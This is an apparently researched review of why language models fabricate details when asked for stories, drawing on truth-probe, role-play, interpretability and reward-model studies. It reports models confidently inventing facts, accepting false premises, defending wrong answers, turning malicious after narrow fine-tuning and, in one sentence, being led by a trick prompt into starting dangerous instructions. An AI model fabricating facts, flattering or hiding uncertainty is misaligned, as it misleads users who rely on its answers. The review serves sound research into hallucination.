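1. Researchers collect short statements that are clearly true or false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 of each.
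2. They run each statement through the model and record the numbers at its last token in one layer, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They test the probe on statements that they left out of step 3.

For activations x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the probe calculates

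score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Scoring doesn't change the model, so researchers can score the same statement with and without a story or character in the prompt.

Probes can be very accurate on text like their training data. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained probes to find unsupported passages in news summaries. The best one for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On an artificial set of contradictions, the best score for the same model was 0.70.

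### What else a probe might detect

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones, more consistent with what came before, and more widely believed. A probe that had learned any of these properties instead of truth could pass the test in step 4. Distinguishing them from truth matters most in role-play, because a Victorian scientific error is false but is a likely and coherent thing for a Victorian character to say.

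Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how context affects probes on models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, the model reads that a picture shows four children playing in water, and the probe then scores the claim that the children are wet. The description should raise that score, and the probes generally responded to relevant context. But their scores often changed even when the researchers replaced the description with an unrelated one or with random characters.

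von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made likelihood and truth point in opposite directions. They showed a model several questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewarded falsehood, so that a wrong answer to the next question became more likely than the right one. In another test, the right answer to 7 + 6 broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer obeyed it. A third gave a character a private false belief. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests, although a new probe that the researchers designed passed them all. They also found that probes built to detect falsehood often fail when a model plays a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther.

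A high score therefore means that the model represents a statement similarly to the true statements in the probe's training data. Those statements may share properties other than truth, so researchers have to rule these out before concluding that the probe measures truth.

### Conversations and stories in Gemma 3

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2026, tried to rule out one alternative. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and had the model process each one with the answer "Yes" and again with "No". They trained a probe on the activations at the answer and summarised its scores as a margin:

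margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If "No" scored 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scored −2, that question would add 5 to the margin. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when non-factual answers do.

The control was a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. One sample reply places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After three turns, a probe trained only on ordinary questions scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. It may have learned to detect the answer expected in context, which is usually true but was now false. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day questions included, still labelled by their real answers. To do well, the new probe had to rely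 on a feature that stayed the same when the expected answer reversed.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. On the retrained probe, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, so the probe now classified answers as non-factual that it had previously classified as factual.

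The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share that matched the answer the researchers considered factual.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

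The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because nobody can check whether a model has conscious experiences. Judging from the percentages, the question sets were also probably small, with perhaps only 22 questions on consciousness. But the margin also flipped when the researchers held a similar conversation with Gemma itself, so the effect did not depend on using another model's script.

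The changes were also easy to reverse. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that they were conscious and the other that they were not, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn where the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role the model is playing and that its underlying knowledge has not changed.

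The experiment closest to story-like prompts replaced the conversation with explicit fiction. A user asked for a science fiction story, the model's reply contained one, and questions about the story's subject followed. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model, but still much less than after the conversations.

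This is evidence against the idea that writing fiction makes a model lose track of what is real, but it comes from only two stories, both written by Gemini 2.5 and edited by the researchers. The questions also came after the story had ended, so the result suggests that invented material has little effect on later answers. It doesn't show how the model represents a false detail while writing it, which is what matters to someone who asks for the story of a real court case. The researchers also didn't test a story told by an assigned character, like the narrators in Park and colleagues' news experiment.

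Other studies suggest why explicit fiction might have little effect. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models often have internal directions that separate descriptions of reality from hypothetical or inconceivable events, so a model may represent a sun-dwelling civilisation as fantasy from the start. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treated claims that were neither true nor false as true and measured how far a model's other truth judgements shifted. Unfamiliar, newly generated claims generally shifted those judgements more than familiar fictional ones did. Lampinen and colleagues' stories were also new but had little effect, perhaps because the request labelled them as fiction.

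### Historical characters and their mistakes

Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that plays Charles Darwin represents Darwin's mistakes as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters. Ten were real people, such as Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have known were false. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the role from anything that changes the scores of all false statements.

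A system prompt describing the character alone changed what the models said. Llama identified itself as the character in every reply to questions about its name, era and occupation, and Qwen did so in 96%. The prompt had much less effect on the truth probe's scores. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones, it raised Qwen's scores for falsehoods the character would believe by only 0.033 relative to falsehoods the character would reject. Only 9 of the 15 characters showed any such gap.

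The results for Llama are harder to interpret. The gap appeared for all 15 characters, but Sturgeon and colleagues give its size as 0.86 in the probe's raw units, which cannot be compared with Qwen's figure. In another layer, the prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, moving them away from the true end of the scale. Believed falsehoods fell by 0.91, less than facts known in the character's era (1.61) and rejected falsehoods (1.88).

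Some of that gap may have little to do with the character. The gap was 0.88 when the researchers replaced the system prompt with question-and-answer pairs about the character's life, 0.67 with the same number of pairs about other characters, and about 0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia facts. This fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that irrelevant context can change a probe's output.

In some cases, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) had a larger effect than prompting. The table shows how far three kinds of fine-tuning moved false statements towards the true end of the 0-to-1 scale. It also shows how often the model defended a false statement that the researchers had written as its own reply, after a user responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

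| Fine-tuning | Llama, shift | Qwen, shift | Llama, defended | Qwen, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 17% |
| Character training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 43% |

Character training teaches a model to prefer in-character answers to its ordinary ones, then trains it on descriptions of itself written in the character's voice. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in other areas too.

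The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The researchers tested emergent misalignment on other kinds of falsehood, including denials of historical atrocities, and the paper describes the character-training shifts as a simple rise in one place and as a gap between believed and rejected falsehoods in another. Still, the difference between the first row and the other two appears in both the probe scores and the models' behaviour. After training on in-character answers, Llama defended 65% of the true statements that its characters would have accepted, but only 14% of the characters' mistakes. When it backed down, it was often still speaking as the character.

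The probe may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Llama's believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after the lightest fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 before any fine-tuning. Even without role-play, then, these statements scored more than a third of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Lampinen and colleagues found that a role could reverse a model's representation of what is factual, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompted roles barely changed it. The two studies used different models, but model size does not explain the contrast. Within the Gemma 3 family, the effect was weaker at 12 billion parameters and almost absent at 4 billion. If size were the deciding factor, Llama, with 70 billion parameters, should have shown a large change.

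The two studies also differed in where they read the activations. Lampinen and colleagues read them at an answer in the model's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn. This could matter because a model playing Darwin might represent a claim differently when someone else makes it, but Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn and report no significant change.

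Length is also a weak explanation. The Gemma conversations ran for several turns, while a system prompt is a single instruction, but giving Llama up to 32 biographical question-and-answer pairs produced no larger a shift than the system prompt did.

The difference more likely comes from what the context contained. In the chakras conversation, the model had already made claims like those in the later questions. The Darwin prompt described his era, manner and field but did not assert that light travels through an aether. In the Gemma conversations, the model's representation of general facts, which hadn't been discussed, also stayed the same. Both results would follow if a role mainly changes how a model represents claims it has already made in that role. To test this, researchers could have one model play Darwin through a long defence of the aether and take both kinds of reading at the end.

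The subjects of the conversations may also matter. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles and compared their average activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers closest to it and bards and ghosts furthest away. Requests for coding help or instructions kept a model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved it away. The consciousness conversation was of this second kind, so it may have produced more change than ordinary role-play would. But Lu and colleagues studied harmful and bizarre replies, not factual errors.

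### A direction linked to making things up

Truth probes score statements, but the same approach can describe how a model is about to behave. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers used prompts to draw out a trait and its opposite, recorded the model's activations during the replies, and calculated the difference between the two sets as a vector for that trait. One of the traits was a tendency to hallucinate. Adding its vector to a model's activations caused the model to make up information, which is better evidence of a causal role than a probe's accuracy.

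They also tried system prompts that ranged from discouraging hallucination to encouraging it. The vector's activity before the reply began predicted how much the model would hallucinate. So a prompt can put a model into a state that favours invention before it starts to reply. But the prompts that encouraged hallucination did so more or less openly, which is a much stronger instruction than a request for a story. Measuring the same vector on matched plain and story-like questions would show whether a story has a similar effect.

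The researchers also used the vectors to search real chat logs for examples that would strengthen a trait in a model trained on them. Romantic and sexual role-play activated the vector for sycophancy, meaning insincere flattery. The examples that promoted hallucination included replies to vague requests. The researchers used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The results for storytelling are less clear. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* reports that disabling the components associated with narrative made the models' open-ended writing less story-like but had no consistent effect on hallucination tests. Storytelling and hallucination may depend on mostly different components, at least in small models.

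### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that helps determine whether a model declines to answer. The researchers traced how groups of activations, which they call features, affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declined by default, because a set of features that leads it to reply that it lacks information was active unless something suppressed it.

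Recognising a name can suppress the model's default of declining to answer. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and things become active and inhibit this default, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The model doesn't recognise the name "Michael Batkin", so the default stays on and it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

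The same failure can happen without any interference. If a model recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person, recognition may suppress the "I don't know" response even though the model has no fact to give instead. The model then produces a plausible guess. It has treated familiarity with the name as knowledge of the answer, rather than contradicting something it had learned.

When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it chose the last word of the second line before starting that line. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When researchers suppressed these features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The form of a text can thus determine some of its content in advance, although these poems made no factual claims.

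In a separate case, a trick prompt led Claude to start giving dangerous instructions. It refused only after finishing the sentence, because features that favour grammar and consistency kept it going. A model that has begun a sentence with an invented detail might stick to that detail for the same reason, but the researchers did not test this.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse. The name experiments used short, direct questions, and nobody has shown whether asking a model to write a scene or play a character weakens its default of declining to answer.

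### Copying a false number from the prompt

The clearest case of a model having the right answer but giving a different one comes from models that describe images. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first asked a model how many objects of a certain kind were in an image, and kept only the images where it counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the image contained, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three.

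With two to four objects, the models usually corrected the false number in the prompt, but they accepted it in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more objects, the acceptance rate approached 80% to 90%. For an image of nine cats, one model described fifty-nine. The models were also less confident of their original counts when there were more objects, which suggests that a false number has the most influence when the model's own evidence is weak.

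The researchers then looked for the cause among the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and noted which changes made the model give the true number. Disabling the three to ten most effective heads together had these results:

| Model | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
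|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers made only a small difference, and the models answered the plain counting question about as well as before or slightly better.

The researchers picked the heads for their effect on counting, so a different task is a fairer test. They used the same heads on prompts that gave an object the wrong colour, such as a request to describe a purple banana when the banana was yellow. The share of replies that accepted the false colour fell from 99% to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% for Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from replies that mentioned no colour.

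LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL process images differently but contain the same language model, and five of their ten most influential heads are identical. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model, and text-only models may have similar heads. If so, these heads could help explain why models accept the false premises that Sathyanathan and colleagues put in their requests. They would not explain details a model invents on its own, since a request for a story needn't contain a false premise to copy.

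## Proposed explanations and how well each fits the evidence

If a story-like prompt makes a model fabricate more, there are five possible reasons, and several could apply at once. The prompt might suggest that fiction is wanted, call for details the model lacks, leave no room for "I don't know", or rest on a mistaken assumption. The model might also build on its earlier fabrications. Nobody appears to have tested any of these explanations directly on story-like prompts, so the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

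### Fiction as the expected kind of text

Language models learn from novels as well as from news reports and encyclopedias. According to the genre explanation, a prompt is evidence about which kind of text should come next, and a model invents more when the evidence points to fiction, because fiction is full of invention. The chance of invention is then a weighted average over genres g:

P(invention | prompt) = sum over all g of P(g | prompt) × P(invention | g, prompt)

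As a hypothetical example, suppose a model invents details in 10% of factual text and 70% of fiction. If there is a 2% chance that it treats a plain question as fiction, the overall chance of invention is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 70%, or about 11%. If a story-like prompt raises the chance of fiction to 60%, the overall chance becomes 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 70%, or 46%. The increase comes entirely from the higher chance of fiction, since the rate of invention within each genre stays the same.

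That is a very large shift for a few words to produce. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fiction after a phrase equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more often the phrase introduces fiction than factual text. Raising the chance of fiction from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 60% (3 to 2) takes a multiplier of about 74. "Once upon a time" might have a multiplier that large. "Tell me the story of" also introduces documentaries and popular history, so its multiplier could be closer to 5, which would raise the chance of fiction to 9% and the chance of invention to 16%. If the genre explanation is right, story-like prompts should differ widely in their effects, and asking for a true story should remove most of the effect.

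The idea goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots as role-players. A language model continues text, and a chatbot's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, so the model continues the conversation as such a character probably would. Its training data also contains a huge range of other characters, from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, and a user can steer the model towards one of them.

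In this account, the model keeps a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one, and each new line narrows it. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. The chatbot has not picked one, so if the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, it may name different objects that all fit its earlier replies.

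The genre mixture extends the role-play account by applying the same structure to kinds of text instead of characters. Shanahan and colleagues do not themselves claim that story-like prompts increase fabrication. They also limit their account to base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as chatbots, and they say it is unclear whether the account holds after that training. Because the further training discourages falsehoods, it might keep a chatbot's answers factual even when the request looks like the start of a novel.

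An online essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, applies similar reasoning to flattery in prompts. It argues that describing a character as clever may improve the character's answers, but that giving the character an IQ of 9,000 should make them worse, because such a description almost certainly comes from fiction, whose narrators need not be truthful. The essay does not measure either effect.

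One premise of the genre explanation, that models represent what kind of text they are processing, has experimental support. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) ran passages through Mistral-7B and trained simple classifiers to identify each passage's type from the model's activations. The best F1 score was 0.98 on model-written passages of five types, including narrative and explanation, and 0.71 on real web pages of eight types, such as news reports and personal blogs. Classifiers did worse on a copy of the network with random weights, so the information came at least partly from what the model had learned.

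However, those passages were already complete, and almost every sentence in a narrative passage shows that it is a narrative. The experiment does not measure what kind of text a prompt leads the model to predict, or whether predicting a narrative makes the model invent more.

Models can also distinguish real things from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) had a model complete sentences such as "Is … real or fictional? It is" for matched pairs, for instance a real river and a fictional one. On average, the model gave the real things a 99.4% probability of being real and the well-known fictional ones 0.2%. A model that can make this distinction could apply different standards to fact and fiction, as the genre explanation requires, but the test did not include a writing task.

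Other results suggest that any genre effect is small. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) gave models structured facts to turn into text, with factual and fictional versions of 912 items. A judge model scored faithfulness to the supplied facts from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.49 for the factual versions and 4.46 for the fictional ones. However, describing supplied data leaves little need for invention in either case. In the activation experiments in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, explicit science fiction also barely affected how Gemma represented facts afterwards.

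The results for different kinds of document are easier to reconcile with the genre explanation. Ortu and colleagues found that textbook chapters were among the most accurate forms, even though they allow plenty of narrative. Under the genre explanation, a model should invent little when writing a textbook chapter because textbooks are a factual genre.

The news experiment is ambiguous. Park and colleagues told their models not to invent facts, which should have signalled factual text, yet about three in five stories about harmful events contradicted the article. But they also described each article in the prompt as a "historical story", which could mean a historical novel as well as a history book. They did not test the prompt without the ban on invention, so we don't know how much worse the stories would have been without it.

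### Details that a story needs

A plain question may need one fact, while a story needs people, places, a sequence of events and usually motives, whether or not the model has learned them. The expected number of fabrications in an answer is roughly

details needed × share the model lacks × share of those that it invents

Suppose, for illustration, that a model lacks 30% of the details it needs, invents half of the missing ones and leaves out the rest. A plain answer that needs one detail will contain 0.15 fabrications on average, and a story that needs twelve will contain 1.8. In both, about 18% of the stated details are false. In this simple case, the demand for detail produces more fabrications per answer but doesn't make each claim less reliable.

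The hallucination rate per claim would rise only if stories need rarer facts than questions do, and they probably do. A story about a court case may describe what people were wearing or why a witness hesitated. A court's opinion will record the county where a farm lay, but it seldom includes those details.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to errors. They connect two tasks, writing true statements and sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, if the researcher counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, they prove that

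error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after the first stage of training. The term before it is also small for a fact such as a birthday, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen from any pattern, so it is bad at telling the right date from wrong ones. By the inequality, it must then also write many wrong dates.

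Kalai and colleagues derive an estimate from a version of this argument. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true. If a story calls for details that the training data mentions once or never, those are the details on which the result predicts the most errors.

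Despite this result, a finished chatbot can avoid those errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, stresses that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This does not contradict *Hallucination is Inevitable*, whose formal definition of hallucination can count "I don't know" as an error.

Several earlier findings fit the explanation that demands for detail lead to hallucination. Models that had almost no facts about Renze wrote 366 anecdotes whose contents an AI grader could seldom confirm. Longer biographies contained a larger share of false claims than shorter ones, as they would if a model used its best-supported facts first. The models Naser tested also had more trouble citing recent papers than famous ones, and recent papers would have been mentioned less often in their training data.

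The place names in the news stories do not fit this explanation. Park and colleagues describe their prompt's call for four illustrated scenes as simply a demand for concrete detail. If that demand added any details, it should have added places. But the stories had 1.24 place names per 100 words, compared with 1.89 in the summaries, or about two per story and six per summary. The stories kept only 32% of the places in the articles, while the summaries kept 56%, at least partly because the stories were shorter. The prompt might still have added motives, gestures or dialogue, which the program did not count.

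Missing knowledge also does not easily explain the errors in the Indian stories that Bhagat and colleagues studied, since the models often got the same details right when answering direct questions. A weaker version of the explanation could still apply if models retrieve a fact less reliably when writing a story that needs a dozen details at once than when answering a question about one.

### Pressure to answer

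The third explanation is that training has taught models to answer even when they are unsure, and that writing a story removes the usual way of declining to answer. Lacking a detail does not by itself force a model to make one up.

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the tests that developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but abstains. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. According to *Why it makes things up*, *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

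Their remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

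p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t = 0 there is no penalty and even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (For t = 0.75 the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

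Test scores influence a model only through developers' decisions, while reward models affect its training more directly. A reward model learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose choices train such models also marked down hedged text, though they did not favour emphatic confidence over plain statements.

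*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions and found that all five penalised stated uncertainty, by between 9.4 and 30.6 percentage points on average. Some penalty is reasonable when the answer is right, because a needless hedge makes it less useful. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than half the time, even though hedging improves a wrong answer. On school mathematics problems, one reward model preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time.

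Kalai and colleagues give a small example of the resulting behaviour. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Shanahan and colleagues propose a test that helps interpret those answers. If a model gives very different answers each time it is asked, it is making them up. If it keeps giving the same false answer, it has probably learned something wrong or out of date, like a model that names France as football world champions because its training data ends before Argentina won in 2022. The birthdays were made up, by this test. Researchers could also apply it to a story by regenerating the story several times, since an invented county should change between versions while a wrongly learned one should mostly stay the same.

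None of this explains why hallucination would be worse in stories than in answers to questions, because the same training applies to both. The explanation depends on whether a story request makes "I don't know" an unnatural reply. That reply is a complete answer when a model is asked which county a farm was in, but an odd one when it is asked for the story of the court case and has learned most of what happened except the county.

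Abstention disappears most clearly in the Academy Awards experiment. When Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4 directly about Best Actor, it made no pick in about 48 of 100 trials. In the scenes, it always made a pick. They write that they chose the format to make the model commit to a prediction, and the prompt required the scene to end with a presenter announcing the winner. So the experiment shows what happens when a story must contain the answer. The direct refusals may also have come from training against making predictions rather than from admitting ignorance.

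A story without that requirement may rule out "I don't know" without forcing the model to invent details, because it can leave out whatever the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues list omitting details among the ways to signal uncertainty, and they contrast a confident "September 30" with a vaguer "Sometime in autumn", which would suit a story well. The scarcity of place names in the news stories suggests that models do leave details out when a prompt lets them.

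The prompt in that experiment also allowed the model to decline if an article was too thin for a 200-word story. The models declined 6 of 2,000 requests because the article had too little information and 23 because it contained no event to narrate, according to an automatic sorting that Park and colleagues did not check. Most articles were probably long enough, so the low numbers are not evidence that the models were reluctant to decline.

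The best support for this explanation comes from the *I-CALM* experiments on plain questions, where permission to say "I don't know" removed most of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers. Raising the announced penalty made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that models work out whether an answer is worth the risk. That result is compatible with a habit learned in training, but it suggests that announcing a threshold in a prompt will achieve little unless developers also train models to respond to it.

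Kalai and colleagues mention only briefly that later training should stop a model from producing confident falsehoods except where these are appropriate, as in fiction. A story about real events is a borderline case. If a model has learned that invention is acceptable in stories, the pressure to answer and the story genre would reinforce each other, and an experiment that changed only one of them might underestimate the effects of both.

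### What the request takes for granted

The prompt "Tell me how the village priest hid the refugees" assumes that there was a priest and that he hid someone. People usually ask about real things, so accepting such assumptions is usually right, and models appear to have learned to do so. A story request can contain more assumptions than a short question because it may name characters, a cause and an outcome. A narrative also has no natural place for a correction.

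According to this explanation, the false assumption in the prompt causes the hallucination, and the story form matters little. A plain question with the same false assumption should therefore lead to almost as much hallucination, while a story request with no false assumption should not cause the problem.

This explanation has stronger direct evidence than the others, though that evidence comes from questions, articles and code. In the experiments by Sathyanathan and colleagues and by Jung and Gonen, models accepted false claims and made-up terms more often when the prompt was worded as if the claims were true and the terms real. The code-request study also fits, since models fabricated less when a request sounded like an open question.

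Models sometimes accept an assumption even when they detect a problem with it. Of the hallucinated responses that Dasu and colleagues collected, 19% included a warning that the task might be impossible or the software might not exist, but then provided the code anyway. Models with at least 80 billion parameters were much better than small models at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but they still fabricated code for 85% of the requests that named nonexistent JavaScript or Rust packages.

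However, false assumptions can explain errors only when the request contains a mistake, so they cannot explain most of the errors in stories. The news articles in the retelling experiment were real reports, and the models still contradicted them. The model itself introduced the misplaced statue in Manipur, in a story it could set anywhere.

### Consistency with earlier text

A false assumption in a prompt can also lead a model to invent further details. Dasu and colleagues report that when a request relied on a guarantee that processors do not give, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted the guarantee as real and made up a supporting quotation from Intel's manual. The fifth explanation is that models build on their own inventions in the same way. Every token depends on the text before it, so once a false detail is in a story, the most probable continuation is one that agrees with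 it.

Suppose a model sets the story of *Loveless v. Diehl* in Polk County, though the farm was in Faulkner County. In the next paragraph it may add a nearby town, the county sheriff and a local judge, all wrong for the same reason. A grader who counts claims will find four errors, though the model made only one independent mistake. This explanation predicts that errors will cluster after the first one, and that the model will often get the same facts right in a separate conversation.

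The best example is snowballing, in which models defended wrong answers with claims they rejected when asked separately. In the activation experiments, replaying another model's conversation changed how Gemma represented claims on the same topic, so the effect does not require a model to have written the earlier text itself.

In those experiments, explicit stories had much less effect than conversations did, so text that is clearly fiction may have less influence on what follows, at least once the story is over.

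A more basic weakness of consistency as an explanation is that it applies only after a first error. Consistency can lead from one fabrication to several, and this may happen more in stories than in lists, since the parts of a story have to fit together. But it doesn't explain why the first fabrication would be more likely in a story, and the link that Sui and colleagues found between narrativity and coherence is too weak to explain it either.

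### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of a story-like prompt at a time. Calling the story true and allowing it to have gaps would be especially useful changes to test. An instruction such as "use only documented facts" does both, so if it reduced hallucination, researchers would not know which change had helped. Calling a story true also strengthens the assumption that its events happened, so the test would need one set of prompts about real events and another about invented ones.

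Asking for a story that needs only one factual detail, such as a county, would test whether stories cause hallucination because they demand many details or because they give the model no way to say "I don't know". If the number of details matters, the model should make up the county about as often as it does in answer to a direct question. If the pressure to answer matters, the model should still make up a county when it hasn't learned the real one.

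In the table, "the effect" means the extra fabricated details in a story-like answer compared with a plain answer about the same event. Each column gives the results we would expect if only that explanation applied.

| Change to the story-like prompt | Genre | Demand for detail | Pressure to answer | False assumptions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a true story | The effect mostly disappears | Little change | Little change | Little change for real events, a larger effect for invented ones | Little change |
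| Allow gaps and "unknown" | Little change | The effect shrinks | The effect mostly disappears | Little change | The effect shrinks, because there are fewer early errors |
| Require only one factual detail | Little change | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains for that detail | Little change | The effect shrinks |
| Ask for the same details as a plain list, with no blanks | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect shrinks |
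| Ask first whether the event happened | Little change | Little change | Little change | The effect mostly disappears | Little change |
| Put a false detail in the first line of the model's story | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | More errors later in the story |
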